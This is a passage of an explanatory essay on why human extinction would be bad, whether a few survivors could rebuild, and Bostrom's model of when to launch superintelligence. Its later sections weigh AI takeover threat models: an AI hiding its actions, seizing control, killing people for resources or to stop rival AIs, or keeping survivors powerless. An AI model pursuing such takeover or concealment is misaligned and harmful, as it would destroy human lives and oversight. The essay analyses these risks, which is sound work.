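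Knutzen himself is sceptical about debts to the past. He also argues that past injustices are a reason to make amends if humanity survives, but denies that they are a reason for it to survive.

Knutzen's own account develops a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon" because some long-term endeavours are incomplete. Knutzen points out that progress became fast only recently. Our ancestors took roughly a million years to move from one style of stone tool to the next, whereas people went from discovering cells to editing genes in a few centuries.

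He distinguishes two ways in which a shared activity can be worth continuing. Art has perpetuation-value, meaning that it can remain worthwhile forever without working towards an end point. Science also has progress-value, because people can get closer to its goal, the systematic understanding of nature. Extinction would be bad partly because it would cut such projects short. Past generations share in the value of these projects, just as relay runners who have already left the track share in their team's win.

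Knutzen thinks scientific progress would mean something even if it didn't change the wellbeing of future people, for example if they found a single theory of all the physical forces or learned how common intelligent life is in the universe. He considers an objection based on a chain of people holding lights, who form a beautiful pattern that could be seen only from space and that nobody will ever see. The exercise is pointless, and a critic can say the same of discoveries that improve no one's life. Knutzen replies that science aims at something valuable and gives meaning to those who take part. This is a fair answer as long as somebody is there to understand the results.

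Knutzen's argument that extinction would leave important projects unfinished would also no longer apply if humanity finished them all. He accepts this consequence because he offers unfinished work as one reason among several against extinction.

### Could extinction be a good thing?

The philosopher David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm. His argument rests on an asymmetry. He claims that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, an empty world has an advantage over ours because it lacks our pain, and it has no matching disadvantage because nobody there is deprived of our pleasures.

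Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second, brought about by people choosing not to have children. He rejects killing because it harms people who already exist, who have an interest in going on living.

The asymmetry implies that a life of eighty blissful years with one pinprick would be worse than no life at all, because the pinprick counts against starting it and the bliss doesn't count in favor. Most people find this impossible to accept, but Benatar accepts it, though he thinks the harm would be tiny. Someone who finds it absurd has good reason to reject the asymmetry, and can explain its appeal more simply by saying that we have strong reasons not to create miserable people and weaker reasons, or none, to create happy ones.

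Arguments from suffering do not depend on this asymmetry. Their premise is that preventing terrible lives matters much more than creating good ones. If 1% of 100 billion future people lived in torment, a billion people would suffer, and someone who thinks no amount of happiness elsewhere can compensate for that would prefer that nobody came after us. Taken alone, this view seems to imply that we should kill everyone painlessly, so its defenders usually add that people have a right not to be killed. Extinction would also leave wild animals to suffer with no one able to help them. The argument depends on a forecast as well as a value judgment, because someone who expected suffering to become rare would have much less reason to want humanity to end.

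### The same three cases

The table applies each account to a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, one that kills everyone, and voluntary childlessness. It assumes that the survivors in the first case recover fully and that future lives would mostly be good.

| What matters | 99% killed | 100% killed | Voluntary childlessness | Are the last survivors' deaths specially bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
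| Future good lives | Terrible, mainly for the deaths | Far worse, because all later lives are lost | Nearly as bad as 100% killed, if the future is large | Yes, in proportion to the future lost |
| People already alive | Terrible | Slightly worse: 80 million more deaths | No harm | No |
| Humanity's own value | Terrible, but humanity survives | Worse: humanity is gone too | Bad, though it wrongs no one alive | Yes |
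| The point of present projects | Terrible, but others carry on | Worse: nobody carries on | Bad if the last generations lose heart or what they value ends | Yes, to a degree that depends on what people value |
| Debts to the past | Terrible, but survivors can honour them | Worse: nobody can honour them | Bad: the living choose not to honour them | Yes |
| Unfinished work | Terrible, and progress stalls | Worse: progress ends | Bad, unless the work is finished first | Yes, until the work is finished |
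| Avoiding the harm of existence | Terrible for the people killed | The extra killing is bad, the empty world afterwards is an improvement | Good | No |

Contractualism fits the second row only loosely. Contractualists usually weigh one person's complaint against another's instead of adding complaints together. Each victim has the same complaint whether or not there are survivors, so contractualists would call the killing wrong for the same reason in both cases.

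On the first account, the last deaths bring an enormous additional loss. If 80 million survivors could have led to 100 billion later people, their deaths also mean the loss of 1,250 future lives per survivor, on average. This additional loss depends on the survivors being a group that could rebuild. Once only a few old people remain, the future is already lost, so the very last death does not add to that loss. In the childlessness case, no death brings the additional loss, because the future is lost through decisions not to have children.

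Accounts based on humanity's value, present projects, debts and unfinished work also make the final step special, but they give little indication of how great a loss it is. Doubling the number of people who would have lived doesn't obviously double our debt to the dead or the value of humanity as a whole. For the final step to be greater than the first, its extra loss would have to outweigh the 7.84 billion more deaths in the first step. It might, but none of these accounts provides a way to measure that loss, and Knutzen explicitly leaves open how much weight unfinished work has. Someone who rejects the total view can therefore think that the last survivors have special importance and still agree with the majority in Schubert's experiments that the first step is greater. Justifying ratios of a million to one would require something close to the first account.

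Several of these reasons can hold at once. A person might give some weight to the deaths of billions, the loss of future good lives and the end of a worthwhile story. The accounts conflict mainly when someone claims that one of them explains all of the harm.

### If AI systems outlive us

Unlike nuclear war or plague, an AI catastrophe might leave successors, in the form of machines that went on thinking, building and perhaps feeling for millions of years. In Salon (2023), Torres uses "terminal extinction" for the permanent end of our species and "final extinction" for its end without any successors. If every human being died and AI systems took our place, that would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. Whether it would also be extinction in the sense of leaving no descendants depends on whether a machine can be a descendant.

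Some people have welcomed the prospect of human extinction. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, hoped to help bring it about. According to Torres, Moravec thought the end of *Homo sapiens* would be a great tragedy unless machines replaced us, in which case it would be very good.

The best argument for this idea comes from the total view. If good lives matter whoever lives them, it shouldn't matter whether they run on neurons or silicon. The 10⁵⁸ lives in Bostrom's estimate are already those of digital minds, so a utilitarian who uses it to show how bad extinction would be can't then dismiss the lives of happy machines. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further and argues that, if we could create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, we should let them replace us.

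Three quantities determine how much of the lost future such successors would replace. Let *c* be the chance that they have experiences, *w* the expected quality of their lives relative to human lives if they do, and *k* the number of their lives divided by the number of lives lost. The expected share replaced is *c* × *w* × *k*. If *c* is 20%, *w* is 0.5 and *k* is 1, the successors make up for 10% of the lost future. If their lives are bad and *w* is −0.5 instead, they add 10% to the loss. These figures are invented, but they show that the sign of *w* matters most, because it determines whether a very large number of machine lives would improve the outcome or worsen it.

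Both *c* and *w* are in serious doubt. No theory of consciousness is generally accepted, and a system trained on human writing could describe feelings fluently whether or not it had any. Intelligence alone wouldn't settle the matter, because a machine might run an economy or prove theorems without experiencing anything. A world with only such machines would contain no wellbeing, so on the total view it would be worth no more than an empty one.

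Experience without good values might be worse than no experience, because an AI could create huge numbers of minds that were useful to it and treat them badly. How the AI replaced us would be evidence of how it would treat those minds. An AI that had killed 8 billion people would have shown that it cared little about human lives, or cared far more about something else, so we would have little reason to expect it to look after other minds. We would have more reason for hope if people had freely handed over the world to an AI.

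The argument is weaker still when extinction is compared with human survival, because living people could also create happy machines, and could take time to find out which machines are capable of happiness. The future lost in extinction therefore includes digital lives we might have created. Successors would improve on that future only if they used it better than people and machines together would have. Even then, the 8 billion deaths would have to be weighed against the improvement.

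On the person-affecting view, machine successors would not make up for those deaths. A happy machine in the year 3000 does not benefit someone whom its predecessor killed in 2030. Successors could matter to people alive now only by affecting them, for example if parents took comfort in the thought that something would remember their children. If humanity died out because everyone chose not to have children, there would be no harm on this view, with or without machines.

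Frick's account depends on what humanity is. If human beings are an essential part of it, successors preserve none of its value, however happy they are. They may have value of their own, but that would not undo the loss, just as building a finer cathedral does not undo the burning of the first. If humanity is a tradition of reasoning, art and moral concern, AI systems developed within that tradition might continue it. Finneron-Burns's worry about the word "humanity" therefore matters, because two people could agree that humanity must survive but disagree about whether a world of machines would count.

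On Scheffler's account, too, much depends on what the machines carry forward. A dying generation might have some reason to go on working if the machines read our books, kept up our causes and thought of themselves as our heirs, but it would have none if their goals were ones no human could recognise. Even sympathetic heirs would probably replace only part of what people are attached to, which includes families, bodies, places and ways of growing up.

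Whether AI could repay a debt to the past depends partly on whom our ancestors meant to benefit. Most of them were thinking of human children, although some scientists might have been glad of any mind that built on their results. They would hardly have felt repaid by an AI that had killed their descendants. Unfinished work is easier to hand over to AI, which could in principle complete our science. Knutzen writes of future human beings carrying the baton, but his argument that no particular person has to carry it could perhaps extend to machines. The machines would have to understand what they had found, however, and a complete physics stored in systems without experiences looks very much like the chain of lights that nobody sees.

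Hear This Idea mentions another reason to avoid extinction, which is that we may be the only intelligent life in the universe. AI successors could address that concern if they were conscious and able to tell right from wrong, even if they didn't address the reasons based on our debts or attachments. But Benatar and people moved by arguments from suffering would see the successors' consciousness as a drawback. They think a world without people would be better because nobody in it could suffer, and billions of conscious machines would bring suffering back.

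## Could a few survivors rebuild?

If the last survivors of a catastrophe matter mainly because humanity could start again from them, we need to know whether it could. First, some people would have to survive the collapse and have children. Then their descendants would have to rebuild cities, science and industry. Finally, the new civilisation would need prospects as good as ours, though Sienicki and Sienicki point out that its institutions and technology could be quite different. The probability of recovery is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

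If the three chances are 95%, 80% and 80%, the probability of recovery is 61%. Even for a very large future, losing the last 1% of people is then only about one and a half times as bad as losing the first 99%. For it to be ten times as bad, each chance would have to be about 97%.

### Living through the collapse

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez has made one of the few detailed attempts to estimate the first chance. She imagined a collapse in which almost all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government stopped working for more than six months. She asked, for each of three starting points, whether humanity would die out within about a generation.

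| Killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Her view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without any damage to infrastructure or the climate.

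Survivors could live for a while on what was left in shops, warehouses and grain stores. Food that would feed 8 billion people for four months would feed 800 million for more than three years, if it didn't spoil. Rodriguez expects leftover supplies to last between one and ten years, which would give people time to learn to farm, fish and find clean water. After a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, many regions might be too cold for ordinary farming, but she expects the cold to last a decade at most.

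People don't always learn to feed themselves in time. The Franklin Expedition's more than one hundred well-equipped men died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit had for millennia. Other expeditions died out in Australia and Florida, where food was much easier to find. But Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest kept their land, seed and tools, that would still leave at least 50 million people who already knew how to feed themselves.

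It also helps if survivors are scattered. Suppose 8 million people survive in *n* separate groups, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is 0.99ⁿ, which falls as *n* grows.

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 800 | About 1 in 3,000 |
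| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

Rodriguez doesn't believe that a group of 100,000 would have a 99% chance of dying out, so she thinks the last two rows are far too pessimistic. But the calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and she warns that it underestimates the risk if they are linked. If there is a 10% chance of something that would kill every group, such as a disease that reached them all, the chance of extinction is at least 10% however many groups there are. Scattering could also be dangerous, because groups that avoided each other for fear of infection might each become too small to last.

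### How few is too few?

The minimum viable population is the smallest number of people who could keep enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, puts it at a few thousand in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025).

A standard formula from genetics shows why such small numbers might be enough. A population of *B* breeding adults keeps (1 − 1/(2*B*))ᵗ of its genetic variation after *t* generations. Over 20 generations, or roughly 500 years, 25 adults would keep 67% of it, 100 adults 90%, and 1,000 adults 99%. Real populations lose variation faster than this because some people have many children and others none, but the loss slows as the population grows.

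Rodriguez gives the example of the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. That is growth of about 1.5% a year. Ashkenazi Jews have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but these didn't stop the population from growing. The example is good evidence that a few hundred people can have enough genetic variety to found a large population, but much weaker evidence that they could survive alone in the ruins of a civilisation, because the 350 lived among much larger populations with farms, markets and towns.

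Earlier bottlenecks, such as the one that Toba may have caused, are limited as evidence for different reasons. The survivors were hunter-gatherers who already had the skills they needed, and a human bottleneck that ended in extinction would have left nobody to study it.

### Getting back to science and industry

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, Hanson (2007) explains why a society's output might fall by much more than the share of people or equipment that a disaster destroys. Productive societies have many kinds of capital, carefully fitted together. A power station, for example, is useless without fuel, a grid, spare parts and engineers. A large disruption breaks these connections and discourages people from cooperating.

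Hanson also points out that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law. If wars ten times as deadly are only about three times as rare, for example, each tenfold increase in deaths adds about three times as much expected harm as the one before. For wars and earthquakes, Hanson finds that most of the expected harm comes from events that would kill most people on Earth. But this result extends a pattern in smaller disasters far beyond the data, since no recorded war or earthquake has come close to that scale. An earthquake that large may also be physically impossible.

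If people differ little in how well they can withstand a disaster, then a disaster slightly worse than one that kills most of them could kill them all. Refuges would deliberately make some people better protected than others. A 2022 paper in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's collection looks at China and Australia in the first two years of COVID-19 and argues that refuges are politically viable and can protect populations.

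There is less historical evidence about rebuilding. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so people could probably invent it again. The Industrial Revolution happened once and then spread, so nobody knows how often farming societies industrialize. Survivors would have books, scrap metal and the knowledge that engines and vaccines are possible. But earlier generations have burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, so survivors might have to rely more on charcoal and water power. It is hard to tell whether the advantages would outweigh having less accessible fuel.

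There has been very little research on whether a few survivors could rebuild. No collapse has ever hit the whole world at once, and when societies fell in the past, others nearby usually kept going. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes that no university has a department for the subject, and that governments have little reason to plan for a future in which they probably won't exist. Academic work includes a 2019 paper on civilisation's long-term prospects by Seth Baum and thirteen colleagues, and Haydn Belfield's chapter on collapse and recovery in the collection *How Worlds Collapse*, described by the P2P Foundation.

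Rodriguez spent only 5 to 10 hours on whether losing half the population would make civilisation collapse, using popular books, newspaper articles and interviews with experts. She set aside the possibilities that survivors would stagnate for ever or end up in a permanent dystopia. Her conclusions therefore support a high value for the first of the three chances. Someone who puts the overall probability of recovery at 90% is mostly guessing about the other two.

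### A smaller population may stay smaller

Survivors might do well but never become as numerous as people are now. If the value of the future depends on how many good lives it contains, a world with half as many people forever loses half that value. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) take up this problem in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, later a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They accept for the sake of argument that all good lives count equally, whenever people live them, and ask whether standard population models support the belief that numbers would recover.

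They first give a way to compare spending on different disasters. Suppose a disaster would destroy a share *u* of current lives and a share *w* of all current and future lives, and that one more dollar lowers its probability by *d*.

1. Governments care about current lives. They spend on each danger until one more dollar saves the same number of current lives everywhere, so *d* × *u* has the same value, λ, for every disaster.
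2. It follows that *d* = λ/*u*. One more dollar buys a smaller cut in probability when the disaster is deadlier, because governments have already paid for the cheapest precautions.
3. For a donor who also counts future lives, the dollar is worth *d* × *w* = λ × *w*/*u*.

Alexandrie and Eden call *w*/*u* the long-term value ratio. Extinction destroys everything, so its ratio is 1. A smaller disaster has a lower ratio only if it destroys a smaller share of the future than of the present, which requires the population to recover at least partly. If the population doesn't recover at all, the donor has no special reason to fund preventing extinction rather than smaller disasters.

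They then consider a disaster that kills people but leaves land, buildings and machines intact, as a pandemic might. Each survivor has more to work with, so wages rise, as they seem to have done after the Black Death. Three models give different accounts of what happens to births:

- In the social determinants model, families aim for the size that their culture considers ideal. Higher wages make no difference, so the population never makes up the loss.
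- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more resources each and can afford more children, so numbers rise until they reach the old limit.
- In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern fertility, higher wages have two effects. People can afford more children, but time spent raising them costs more in lost pay. If the second effect is stronger, people have fewer children and the population falls further.

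The table shows a simple run of each model. Each run starts with a disaster that kills half of a stable population of 8 billion, and a generation lasts 25 years. In the social determinants run, each adult has one child on average, which keeps the population constant. In the Malthusian run, children per adult rise with the square root of resources per person. In the Barro-Becker run, the first three generations have 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 children per adult, and later ones have one. These fertility figures are invented to show the three patterns.

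| Population in billions | Social determinants | Malthusian | Barro-Becker, with further decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the disaster | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| One generation later | 4.0 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Two generations later | 4.0 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Three generations later | 4.0 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| In the long run | 4.0 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| Share of all lives lost over 10,000 years | 50% | 0.3% | 66% |
| Long-term value ratio | 1 | 0.006 | 1.3 |

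Using realistic parameter values in the Barro-Becker model, Alexandrie and Eden found that the population partly recovers if the disaster kills less than about 13% of people, and falls further if it kills more. The long-run loss is largest relative to the initial loss when about 35% of people die. It is then a little under 2.4 times the initial loss, so the long-run population is more than 80% smaller. They caution that this shows only that such an outcome is possible.

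In these models, the long-term loss from Parfit's 99% war depends on whether the population recovers. If the 80 million survivors grew by 1% a year, they would reach the old limit of 8 billion in about 460 years, and over 10,000 years humanity would lose only 3.6% of the years of life it would otherwise have had. If the population stayed at 80 million forever, the war would destroy 99% of future life as well as 99% of the present population, and extinction would destroy the rest. The loss from the war would then be 99 times as great as the further loss from extinction, even on the impersonal view.

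A war would also destroy factories and cities. If it killed half the people and destroyed half the capital, each survivor would have as much capital as before. Wages would stay the same, so people would have no economic reason to have larger or smaller families, and the population would remain at half its former size. In a later summary, Alexandrie adds that even the Malthusian model predicts no recovery if natural resources shrink in the same proportion.

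### How long could the loss last?

Alexandrie and Eden use malaria nets to show how much depends on whether a change in population lasts. Saving a life with nets costs about $5,000. To keep capital per person constant, a donor would also have to add one person's share of capital. World output is about $12,000 per person a year, and roughly a third of that, $4,000, comes from capital. If capital earns 10% a year before wear and tear, each person's share is $40,000, so saving the life and adding the capital costs $45,000 in total.

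They then assume that the extra person makes the population larger by the same proportion forever, and that the future will contain 10²⁴ lives. On those assumptions, $100 adds about 275 billion lives, more than 1,000 times an earlier estimate for spending the same money on biosecurity to prevent extinction. They don't think anyone should take this figure literally. Nearly all of it comes from the assumption that the effect never fades.

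There are good reasons to doubt that assumption. If each adult had 1.01 children on average, the population would double every 1,700 years or so until something limited it. Killing half of humanity would then set growth back by about 1,700 years instead of permanently halving the population. Alexandrie and Eden themselves mention that cloning or digital minds could transform reproduction, and that Malthusian limits could return, either because people who want large families pass on that preference or because AI drives growth until energy or land runs short. They cite Arenberg and colleagues, who doubt that inherited fertility would be enough to keep the population growing. Population size may also affect how fast technology advances, which their models leave out.

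A published objection to the ratio is that governments can't buy separate protection against a pandemic that kills 35% of people and one that kills everyone. Better monitoring and vaccines make both less likely, so no single ratio applies to each dollar spent. This makes it harder to show that extinction deserves the most money, or that any smaller disaster deserves more than extinction.

It seems plausible that a population could stay smaller for centuries, but much less plausible that family sizes would follow the same rule for a billion years. These models therefore reduce confidence in full recovery without making permanent loss likely.

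### If the cause is still there

Unlike a pandemic or a war, a superintelligence might still be looking for scattered groups of survivors centuries later. Even groups far apart would then no longer have independent chances of survival, and that independence was one of Rodriguez's main reasons for optimism.

Suppose survivors would have a 90% chance of recovery if the AI were gone and no chance if it remained in control. If the probability that it remains in control is *q*, the chance of recovery is 0.9 × (1 − *q*). This chance falls below one half when *q* exceeds about 44%, which reverses Parfit's ranking of the two steps.

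Some AI catastrophes would leave no AI in control. A person might use AI to build a weapon, or an AI system might kill the people it needs to run its power stations and stop working soon afterward. Survivors would then face much the same problems as after a pandemic or war.

Vermeer's team at RAND began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and that the other two could in principle kill everyone but would be immensely difficult to use in this way. In a pandemic, for example, some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would still have to reach them. According to Scientific American, the AI would need all of the following:

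- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that could cause it
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could take control first and kill people later. Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or about 0.01%. An AI in control could take as long as it liked to cause extinction, by any means.

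The Dutch surrender doesn't show that an AI could defeat every government, but the reply is right that RAND's approach has a gap. Calculating how many people would survive one attack is useful only if the survivors would then be free to hide, resist and rebuild. RAND's last condition partly covers this, because an AI that could keep operating without people could also keep attacking the survivors.

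### Would a takeover leave survivors?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think a takeover by superintelligence would leave nobody alive. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests that an AI could use the resources that keep people alive for other purposes, such as fueling space probes. He thinks it would probably act even earlier, to stop people from building rival AIs.

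Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, disagrees in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He estimates that if AIs that act against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, the expected death toll is about 50% of people, and the chance of extinction within 300 years is 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he shows how he reached his figures.

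| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid industrial growth makes the Earth uninhabitable or uses it up | 15% | About 30% |
| The AI wants people dead, or drastically altered against their will | 4% | Not given |
| The AI kills people to seize or keep power | 5%, if growth does not cause extinction | About 25%, if growth does not cause extinction |
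| All causes together | About 25% | About 50% |

In the 75% of cases without extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people killed is 25% + 0.75 × 35%, or about 51%.

Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no reason to keep people alive would kill them all, probably as a side effect of its industry. But he thinks sparing them would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so very slight concern for people might be enough. He puts the chance of at least that much concern at 85%, and the chance that such concern would fail to protect people at 20%. It might fail because the AI was in a hurry, rival AIs were racing each other, or the AI never got round to something so unimportant to it. Together, these estimates give a chance of about 70% that slight concern exists and is enough.

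One reader of the notes accepted this reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at 10% to 15% at most. The reader argued that if developers had made an AI care about people in the right way, it probably wouldn't have taken over. Replacing 85% with 15% lowers Greenblatt's figure from about 70% to 12%. Most of the disagreement between him and people who expect extinction seems to be about how likely an AI is to care, which nobody has a good way to measure.

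Sparing people would take few resources, but this only partly answers Soares, whose worry about rivals has nothing to do with resources. An AI that was still insecure might kill billions of people to protect itself, a possibility that Greenblatt's third row includes, but a completely secure AI could keep people from building rivals without killing them. People's survival might therefore depend on how easily the AI won.

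### Alive but not in charge

If a takeover left survivors, Greenblatt's estimates imply that they would number about 5.2 billion on average. That is millions of times the minimum viable population, and many of them might have plenty of food. They could still have almost no chance of recovery if the AI never gave up control.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, compares people who survive an AI takeover to giant pandas. The AI might create a future of almost no value and still choose to conserve *Homo sapiens*, as people have conserved pandas. Pandas may be safe and well fed, but people decide where pandas live and how many there are. If people lived like this permanently, it would be an existential catastrophe.

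How much the survivors matter therefore depends on one's moral view. On the person-affecting view, the difference between a takeover that kills everyone and one that kills 35% of people is 5.2 billion lives, which is most of what is at stake. On the impersonal view, both may lose almost the whole future. Greenblatt says moderate disagreements about the death toll shouldn't change what most people do, since a takeover would probably make the future much worse anyway.

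If an AI kept billions of people healthy and happy on Earth for a billion years, much of the happiness that Parfit hoped for would still exist. Only someone who expected people to settle space, or who thought self-government essential to a good future, would have to say that nearly everything was lost. But an AI that cared only slightly about people might not treat them this well. As Greenblatt notes, it could keep them alive in a shelter while it boiled the oceans and destroyed all other life.

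## How much extinction risk would longer lives justify?

Anyone who counts only the people now alive has a strong reason to want superintelligence, because all of them will die unless medicine improves enormously. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting, on this view, for a chance at far longer lives. In his simplest model the answer is up to 97%, although he had earlier proposed Maxipok, the rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

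Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison other writers have used. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but will die soon without the operation. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die without it, though more slowly.

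### Launch now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without it people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If a launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%. People with a constant yearly risk of dying *m* live 1/*m* more years on average, or about 1,400 years in this case.

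If *x* is the catastrophe probability, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general version uses the hazard rate before launch, *m*₀, the hazard rate after a successful launch, *m*₁, and weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ for how good a year of life is before and after. Launching is then better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

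The table applies this formula to a large and a small gain in lifespan.

| Expected years after a successful launch | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The argument depends on counting only people who are alive now. Under that assumption, gaining even 20 years of life would justify a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, so the argument doesn't require near-immortality.

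These limits apply to the chance of extinction. Bostrom adds that people might tolerate an even higher chance, plausibly 100%, of launching a superintelligence with the wrong goals, because it might not kill everyone. The 100% figure is right only if the survivors also live much longer. If a takeover killed half of humanity and left the rest with their usual 40 years, the limit would rise only from 97.1% to 98.6%. In a footnote, he also lets the probability of catastrophe stand for the expected share of people killed. This would make it acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years.

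### How long to wait

Launching later may be better than launching now, because safety researchers can use the time to lower the risk. But some people will die while they wait. Suppose the catastrophe probability *p* falls at a proportional rate *s*. For each person alive, a year's delay then has three effects:

- The risk falls by *sp*, and success is worth 1/*m*₁ years, so the gain is *sp*/*m*₁.
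- The person has one more year of ordinary life.
- The person may die before the launch, with probability *m*₀, and lose an expected (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the two gains exceed the loss. Multiplying everything by *m*₁ gives *sp* + *m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *p*), so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*).

If the risk is already lower than this, the best time to launch is now. The rule is equivalent to the formula in Bostrom's appendix for the best launch date.

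If people have 40 years left on average, *m*₀ is 2.5% a year. If safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, *s* is about 5.1% and the threshold is 32%. A starting risk of 50% takes about 9 years to fall to that threshold. The table shows the results of longer and shorter delays. Its last column, which is not part of Bostrom's model, gives the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch if other dangers carry an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year.

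| Delay in years | Risk at launch | Share of present people still alive at launch | Expected years left per person now alive | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 700 | 50% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 98% | 718 | 52% |
| 2 | 45% | 95% | 733 | 55% |
| 9 | 32% | 80% | 774 | 68% |
| 20 | 18% | 61% | 713 | 80% |
| 40 | 6% | 37% | 507 | 90% |
| 64 | 2% | 20% | 309 | 92% |

People now alive do best with a delay of about nine years. A planner who cared only about humanity's survival would wait much longer. Most earlier work on the problem took this impersonal perspective, including the economist Charles Jones's models of growth and extinction risk. Bostrom also cites Binder's 2021 model, in which the planner should launch when the proportional growth rate of the chance of success falls to the background extinction hazard. If that hazard is *h*, success ends it, and safety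 progress reduces the launch risk at a proportional rate *s*, the planner launches when the risk reaches *h*/(*h* + *s*). With *h* at 0.1% a year and the same safety progress as before, that happens after some 64 years, at a risk of about 2%.

The two rules have the same form and differ mainly in the hazard. While waiting, a person now alive faces a 2.5% chance of dying each year in Bostrom's model, 25 times humanity's 0.1% chance of ending. Binder noted that governments and other actors who care mostly about their own survival will therefore accept larger risks than are best for humanity. For example, a state that put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year would launch at a risk of 16%.

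Initial risk and the speed of safety progress both affect the best delay, though not always in the expected direction. The next table uses Bostrom's formula to calculate the best delay, in years, for five levels of initial risk and five speeds of safety progress.

| Initial risk | 0.1% yearly progress | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 0.6 |
| 20% | Now | Now | Now | 3.2 | 2.6 |
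| 50% | Now | Now | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 80% | Now | 14 | 18 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 17 | 31 | 21 | 10 | 4.8 |

In the model, long delays are best only when the initial risk is high and progress is neither very slow nor very fast. Very slow progress means that waiting gains too little to be worth the deaths, while with very fast progress a few years are enough. If there is no progress at all and the risk is above 97%, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

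### Does the model exaggerate the cost of waiting?

A constant death rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. Most people have a low risk of dying for decades and a high one near the end, so a short delay would lead to far fewer deaths than in the model.

This doesn't change the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends only on average years left. But it matters a great deal for timing, because the threshold depends on the death rate at the moment of decision. A death rate of 0.8% lowers the threshold from 32% to 12%, and the best delay, starting from a 50% risk, grows from 9 years to 28. The death rate of the people now alive would rise as they aged, so their best delay lies between 9 and 28 years.

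A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. Waiting a year would barely reduce this person's life expectancy, so while they are young they should prefer to wait for any real improvement in safety.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds three complications to the basic model. The table applies them one after another to the case with a 50% starting risk and 5% yearly progress.

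| Assumptions | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9 years | 32% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 15 years | 23% |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | 6 years | 37% |
| The same, with extra years worth less and less | 9 years | 31% |

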